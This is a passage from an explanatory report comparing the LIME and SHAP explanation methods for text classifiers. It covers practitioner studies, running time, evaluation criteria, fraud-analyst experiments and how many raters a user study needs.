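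Participants could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method, which multiplies each input by the network's sensitivity to it, in only 7 per cent. Kernel SHAP's figure covers comparisons with all five other methods, so it does not mean that two thirds of participants preferred it to LIME.

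The reasons participants gave for their choices are little help in judging which method is better for text. Of the reasons for choosing Kernel SHAP, 36 per cent were that it suits tabular data, 25 per cent that it was more familiar, and 14 per cent that it was a better method in general, with one participant calling it "more methodical than LIME". Over half of the reasons for choosing LIME were also that it suits tabular data.

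Across all six methods, a third of the reasons participants gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared. In almost another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition. That criterion would have counted against the chart showing that the atheism classifier relied on the word "Posting".

Nineteen participants also described their everyday work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreements in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way of deciding. Only two suggested measuring faithfulness or something similar. When the researchers asked the 19 which methods they preferred, nine named both LIME and SHAP, and three named only LIME.

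Most of these people worked mainly with tables, and only six of the 19 used explanations for text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) provides better evidence about text. Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people from industry and five academic researchers. The interviewees used explanations for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs.

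Eight of the 15 had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. The researchers report that everyone had used at least one of the two, so by these counts nobody had used both. Some had compared SHAP or LIME with other kinds of explanation, but apparently none could compare the two with each other from experience.

The interviewees wanted explanations that were faithful and simple. One asked that an explanation "actually reflects what the model does". Supporters of either LIME or SHAP can cite these preferences, because LIME's short chart is simpler and either method may be more faithful, depending on the classifier and the test.

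Eleven of the 15 participants said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Dhaini and colleagues do not break this down by method, so it is not evidence for LIME or for SHAP. The sample was small, and most of the 94 people the researchers contacted did not take part. But the participants had experience explaining language models, so their dissatisfaction is unlikely to come from not knowing how to use the tools.

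Several practitioners had trouble judging whether an explanation was any good. They said they lacked agreed measures, benchmarks for comparing methods, and texts in which people had marked the correct reasons. Others found that explanations they understood were unclear to their clients or project partners. Some complained that nobody maintained the software libraries they needed.

### Running time

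The interviewees also mentioned how much computing power explanations need and how long they take to appear. With LIME and SHAP, the computing power and the delay depend mostly on how fast the classifier is and how many altered texts the user allows.

In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, an explanation from either method took about 30 seconds with the two RoBERTa detectors, for which LIME made 1,000 copies. With the much slower DetectGPT, it took about 415 seconds, even though LIME made only 500 copies. If time grows in proportion to the number of copies, LIME's default of 5,000 would take about two and a half minutes with RoBERTa and more than an hour with DetectGPT.

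Explaining the 3,090 issues in Ledel and Herbold's study with one method would take nearly 26 hours at 30 seconds per issue. LIME would take more than five days with five times as many copies. These times depend on the computer's speed and the length of the issues.

General statements about which method is faster are therefore unreliable. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that LIME takes more computation than SHAP, but it compares LIME with specialised variants such as TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP is fast because it uses the structure of decision trees, so it does not work on a transformer. Gradient-based methods work on transformers, and Atanasova and colleagues found that these methods took considerably less computation than LIME or Shapley sampling.

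Limiting the number of altered texts saves time but can also make explanations worse. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, a bachelor's thesis on a fact-checking model, Simons (2023) used only 300 altered texts each for LIME and Kernel SHAP. Both did worse than Integrated Gradients, and Simons suggests that they may have needed more altered texts. The model accepts up to 512 tokens, and for a text near that limit, a regression on 300 altered texts would have fewer observations than scores to estimate.

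Whether the delay matters depends on the job. A moderator handling a stream of comments cannot wait 30 seconds for each explanation. Developers who sort bug reports could have the explanations computed overnight, or request one only when they doubt a label. For them, waiting two and a half minutes for a less noisy LIME chart may be reasonable.

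## What a sound comparison must measure

Running time is easy to measure, but practitioners said they lacked agreed measures of an explanation's quality. The eight goals that ten experts used to rate LIME and SHAP explanations of architecture debt do not solve this problem, because most of them describe the classifier or the software around it, and a reader cannot judge those goals from a chart.

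### Where the eight goals came from

The goals come from a survey of research papers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in which Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted researchers' reasons for wanting explainable models into nine goals. Informativeness was the most common, while only one paper mentioned privacy awareness. In *User-Centered Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Al-Ansari, Al-Thani and Al-Mansoori (2024) later reviewed 101 studies with human participants to see which goals they addressed. Sutoyo and colleagues drew on that review for their eight goals, which are the original nine without privacy awareness, and adapted the definitions from both works.

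Barredo Arrieta and colleagues were classifying papers by aim, so they did not need goals that a reader could score. They note that trustworthiness is hard to quantify. Their list mixes properties of explanations with properties of models, and the two kinds require different evidence to show whether a goal has been met.

| Goal | What it describes | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | The explanation and its readers | Whether the intended readers can answer questions about it |
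| Informativeness | The explanation and the decision | Whether people decide better with it than without it |
| Confidence | The classifier's probabilities | Whether predictions with a probability of 0.9 are right nine times in ten |
| Trustworthiness | The classifier | How often it is right on new issues |
| Fairness | The classifier and its training data | Whether it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others |
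| Transferability | The classifier | How well it does on a project left out of its training |
| Interactivity | The software | What users can query or change |
| Causality | The events behind the text | What happens when someone changes the supposed cause |

Readers can judge accessibility and informativeness from an explanation to some extent. The other ratings are harder to interpret. LIME's lead on transferability is as puzzling as its lead on fairness, since both methods explained the same classifier. Interactivity depends on how the researchers presented the charts, because SHAP's text plot responds to clicks but a static picture of it does not. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, a 2025 review, also separates the core system from its explanation.

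Experts who rated the explanations for fairness may have been asking a sensible question, which is whether a chart would help them notice bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treat fairness, causality and trust as separate from interpretability, but argue that explanations can help people check for them. For example, seeing the project name "camel" near the top of a chart could alert an expert that the classifier may not transfer to other projects. But one expert might give a high fairness rating because a chart would reveal bias, and another because it showed none, and the average rating does not distinguish the two. Researchers could get a clearer answer by training a classifier to rely on a project's name and counting how many readers notice.

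### Why a causality rating measures an impression

A word can be a cause in two senses. It may have caused the classifier's answer, which anyone can test by replacing the word and running the classifier again. Or it may describe something that caused a problem in the software, which no test on the classifier can establish. For example, rewording "cyclic dependency" in a bug report may lower the predicted probability of debt, but it doesn't remove the dependency from the code. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues point out that a model learns only correlations, so explaining it can at best suggest causes to test later.

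People who rate a chart perform neither test. They see a long bar beside "dependency", a word they already associate with bad architecture, and the connection seems convincing. LIME's causality score measures how convincing it seemed, and a clear chart could seem just as convincing even if its word scores were wrong.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a better test, counterfactual simulation. Participants see a text, the model's output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output. Researchers can then make that change and run the classifier to check whether the answer was right.

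### Six criteria

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews papers from major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced an explanation method, one in three supported it only with examples, and one in five tested it with users. The review lists twelve properties of a good explanation but does not cover fairness or causality.

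Much of the dispute between LIME and SHAP concerns two of the twelve properties, compactness and completeness. LIME's short chart is more compact, while SHAP's scores are more complete because they account for the whole prediction. Nauta and colleagues say that explanations need to balance the two. They also report researchers' concern that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that follow the model more closely. A comparison therefore needs some measures that do not depend on readers' opinions.

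The following six criteria cover the main points on which supporters and critics of the two methods disagree.

| Criterion | Measure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change in the classifier's output after altering the top words, compared with random words | Rewarding sensible-looking reasons that the classifier did not use |
| Stability | Agreement between scores after new random seeds or small edits that leave the output the same | Treating a chance result as a reason |
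| Users' performance | Quality of decisions with the explanation, without it and with a random one | Assuming that an explanation people like is useful |
| Perceived clarity | Ratings from the intended readers, alongside questions with right answers | Choosing an explanation that people cannot or will not read |
| Time taken | Seconds per decision, reported together with mistakes | Overlooking the cost of reading, or mistaking haste for ease |
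| Detection of wrong predictions | Share of wrong labels that people reject, and share of right labels that they accept | Choosing an explanation that makes mistakes more convincing |

The table omits plausibility because a higher value is not always better, as the atheism classifier showed. Nauta and colleagues also distinguish plausibility, which they call coherence, from faithfulness, which they call correctness.

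Detecting wrong predictions needs a separate measure because overall accuracy can hide differences between explanations. Suppose a classifier labels 40 issues and gets 10 of them wrong. One group of developers, given one explanation, accepts 28 of the 30 correct labels but rejects only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. A second group, given another explanation, accepts 24 correct labels and rejects 7 wrong ones. Both groups make 31 correct decisions, but the first accepts 35 of the 40 labels, and accepting all of them would have given 30 correct decisions. If accepting wrong labels does serious harm, the second explanation is much better.

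The criteria also need different kinds of test. Computers can measure faithfulness and stability without participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally-grounded evaluation. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as forward simulation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real job. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test should match the claim. A claim that LIME helps project managers therefore requires a test with project managers, even if LIME does well on automated word-deletion tests.

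### What a software toolkit can cover

Some of this work no longer needs custom code. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a free toolkit that compares eight explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP's partition explainer, on transformer text classifiers. It measures faithfulness, plausibility and complexity.

The toolkit replaces ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which delete whole words, with "soft" versions. These hide a random part of each token's internal representation, and the token's score determines how much. The aim is to avoid the misleading results that complete deletion can produce. These are some of the results for a transformer that classified film reviews:

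| Measure | Better value | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | Higher | 0.089 | 0.118 |
| Soft sufficiency | Lower | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Performance as top words are masked (AUC-TP) | Lower | 0.488 | 0.515 |
| Performance as top words are dropped (N-AUC) | Lower | 0.920 | 0.947 |
| Match with words people marked (AUPRC) | Higher | 0.249 | 0.290 |
| Complexity of the scores | Lower | 0.0118 | 0.0117 |

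LIME did better on three of the four faithfulness measures, and SHAP matched people's choices more closely. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small gaps may mean little. The two methods had nearly equal complexity scores, even though LIME has a reputation for simplicity. That reputation rests on its short chart, but the complexity score measures how evenly a method spreads importance over the words, not how many of them the reader sees.

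Even the verdict on which method is most faithful depends on which metrics one emphasises. The paper calls DeepLIFT the most faithful method, "particularly on soft metrics", but Saliency, which uses raw gradients, scored best on both soft metrics.

EvalxNLP lists no stability metric and does not test whether explanations help people. Twenty people rated the toolkit itself, mostly favourably, but their ratings don't help in choosing an explanation method. A team could use the toolkit for the first criterion in the table above but would have to organise its own tests for the other five.

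### Measuring the real goal

Two experiments on payment fraud show how much the result of a comparison depends on which outcome it measures. Their lessons about study design apply to text classifiers, but their results for LIME and SHAP may not, because the experiments used transaction data and a model built from decision trees.

In the first experiment, Jesus, Belém and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) had three professional fraud analysts approve or decline real purchases from an online shop. The researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62.0 per cent of the time with the transaction data alone, and 51.0 per cent when they also saw the model's risk score. When explanations were added to the data and score, accuracy was 58.6 per cent with LIME and 59.7 per cent with SHAP. Neither result differed significantly from those without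 explanations, but the analysts were significantly faster with explanations than with only the data.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new transactions. This time 15 per cent were fraudulent, the actual rate among transactions sent for review. Analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The main outcome was the share of possible revenue the shop lost through wrong decisions. The researchers assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase cost the shop $300 and that blocking a genuine one cost $80.

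| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |

(The times include ten minutes for every case passed to a senior colleague.)

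The risk score raised accuracy significantly but did not noticeably reduce losses. It mostly helped analysts avoid blocking genuine purchases, which costs less than approving fraudulent ones. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest losses, although their results did not differ significantly from those with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts by about 16 seconds per decision (p = 0.01) without improving their decisions. Random features did about as well as either method.

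The earlier paper found that explanations improved speed compared with the transaction data alone, but it reported no significant gain in accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues say that it did report one, and they describe their own conclusion as drastically different. Their experiment compared explanations with the risk score, which the analysts would have had anyway. The conclusions therefore differ partly because of this change in baseline, as well as the new outcome and the more realistic mix of cases.

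The analysts' opinions were again a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. They said they were sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the score alone, by over 10 percentage points, but their decisions were no better.

For a classifier of bug reports, developer hours wasted on wrong labels might be the equivalent of lost revenue. Labelling a bug as a feature request could delay its repair by weeks, while the opposite mistake may waste ten minutes of someone's time. The team that uses the classifier has to estimate these losses before the experiment, because otherwise the researchers could choose weights that favour one method.

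### Setting up the comparison

Both methods should appear in the same display unless the display is also being tested, as in the experiment that pairs each of two methods with each of two displays. Jesus and colleagues showed six features for every method, with the same layout, colours and plain-language names. With text, researchers also need to limit the total number of highlighted words. If the limit is ten, SHAP's phrase "the connection might change" should count as four words.

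Each participant should see the methods in random order, with different issues for each method so that practice on the first does not help with the second. In the second fraud experiment, analysts instead saw SHAP first among the explanations and the random and irrelevant features last. Amarasinghe and colleagues concede that SHAP may have seemed slower partly because the analysts had not yet learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

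A sound comparison needs a group that sees no explanations, but that group sets a low bar. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation will satisfy people more than none. In their experiment on teaching chess, an empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one was that the move attacked the king and rook at once. For text, randomly highlighted words can serve as the empty explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a demanding baseline, which is explanations written by people. An experienced maintainer could mark the words that justify a label, and LIME and SHAP would have to come close to those markings.

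The participants should come from the audience that will use the explanations, and they should see wrong predictions as well as right ones. Including enough mistakes is hard if the classifier is accurate. At 94 per cent accuracy, it would mislabel two or three of 40 randomly chosen texts. Researchers can add more mislabelled texts, but people may check labels more carefully when mistakes are common. A reasonable compromise is to run the main test at the classifier's natural error rate and a separate one with extra mistakes.

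A comparison should report the spread of the differences between each person's two ratings, which the architecture study left out. It should also report how much the raters agreed and how many cases that figure is based on, since agreement was low among the three raters of bug explanations. In the first fraud experiment, the analysts agreed on 85 per cent of decisions with LIME and 64 per cent with SHAP. These percentages fit a set of only 13 shared transactions per method, so the difference may be less meaningful than it looks.

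Finally, researchers should name one main outcome in advance. If two methods are really equal on eight independent measures, the chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference at the 5 per cent level is about 34 per cent.

### How many raters a preference needs

Suppose that 60 per cent of the intended users prefer LIME and 40 per cent prefer SHAP. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this preference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If each person casts one vote, the usual approximation for the number of raters is

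$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The square roots measure how much single votes vary, first if raters have no overall preference and then if they split 60 to 40. The denominator is the distance between the true share and an even split. Halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of raters needed.

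| True preference | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 783 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 |
| 80 to 20 | 20 |

These figures count only people who state a preference. If one in ten is undecided, as in the architecture study, detecting a 60 to 40 preference requires about 216 participants.

Ratings require fewer people than votes if the gap between the two methods' average ratings is large. If everyone rates both methods and the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, detecting an average gap of 0.3 points requires about 128 people. Detecting a gap of 1.2 points requires ten.

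Few experiments of this kind have enough participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer, too few for meaningful conclusions by the review's standard, and only six of those mention this limitation.

Recruiting experts is the main obstacle. Sutoyo and colleagues invited 17 and got ten, so recruiting 194 at the same rate would have taken about 330 invitations. There may not be that many senior researchers who specialise in technical debt. Ordinary users are easier to find. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers calculated that they needed 318 people to detect a medium-sized effect in an experiment with six conditions, and they recruited 320 online at $6.10 each, or less than $2,000 in total before fees. Software developers would cost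 more to recruit, but they are the intended audience.

Asking each expert to judge more issues has limited benefit because one person's votes tend to be correlated. If ten experts each vote on 20 issues and the correlation between one person's votes is 0.3, their 200 votes carry about as much information as 30 independent votes. Even with thousands of issues per expert, the equivalent number of independent votes would not exceed about 33.

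The number of texts matters too, particularly when researchers want to replace raters with automated measures. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that 25 to 30 explanations per dataset were enough to detect only strong correlations (about 0.5 or more) between such measures and people's ratings. The researchers accepted this limit for a first study because a measure that tracks ratings only weakly would be a poor substitute for raters.

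### What ten experts can establish

A study with ten experts can detect a very large difference in ratings, such as LIME's lead on accessibility, but it is too small to show which method experts prefer when the vote is close. If experts overall preferred one method by 60 to 40 and nine experts in the study chose a side, the vote would be statistically significant only about 7 per cent of the time.

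Ten people are also enough to find many of the problems with an explanation. If part of the display confuses one reader in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that it will confuse at least one of the ten. This is why the comments about SHAP's confusing plot and the uninformative words are valuable, even though they do not show how common the complaints are. A small study can also reveal badly worded questions and help researchers estimate how much responses vary, which they need to know to plan a larger one.

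Sometimes only a few people will use the explanations. The three fraud analysts were all the analysts available for that job, and each condition in the second experiment covered 500 transactions. Amarasinghe and colleagues assigned transactions to conditions at random and used statistical models that allowed for differences between the analysts. This design can show whether explanations help those three analysts, but not whether they would help analysts elsewhere. A software team choosing between LIME and SHAP for its own five maintainers could run the same kind of experiment.

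In a larger comparison, it makes sense to reserve experts for the work only they can do. Ten specialists in architecture debt could agree on the correct labels for the test issues, estimate what each kind of mistake costs, and mark the words that justify each label. A few hundred developers could then make the decisions.
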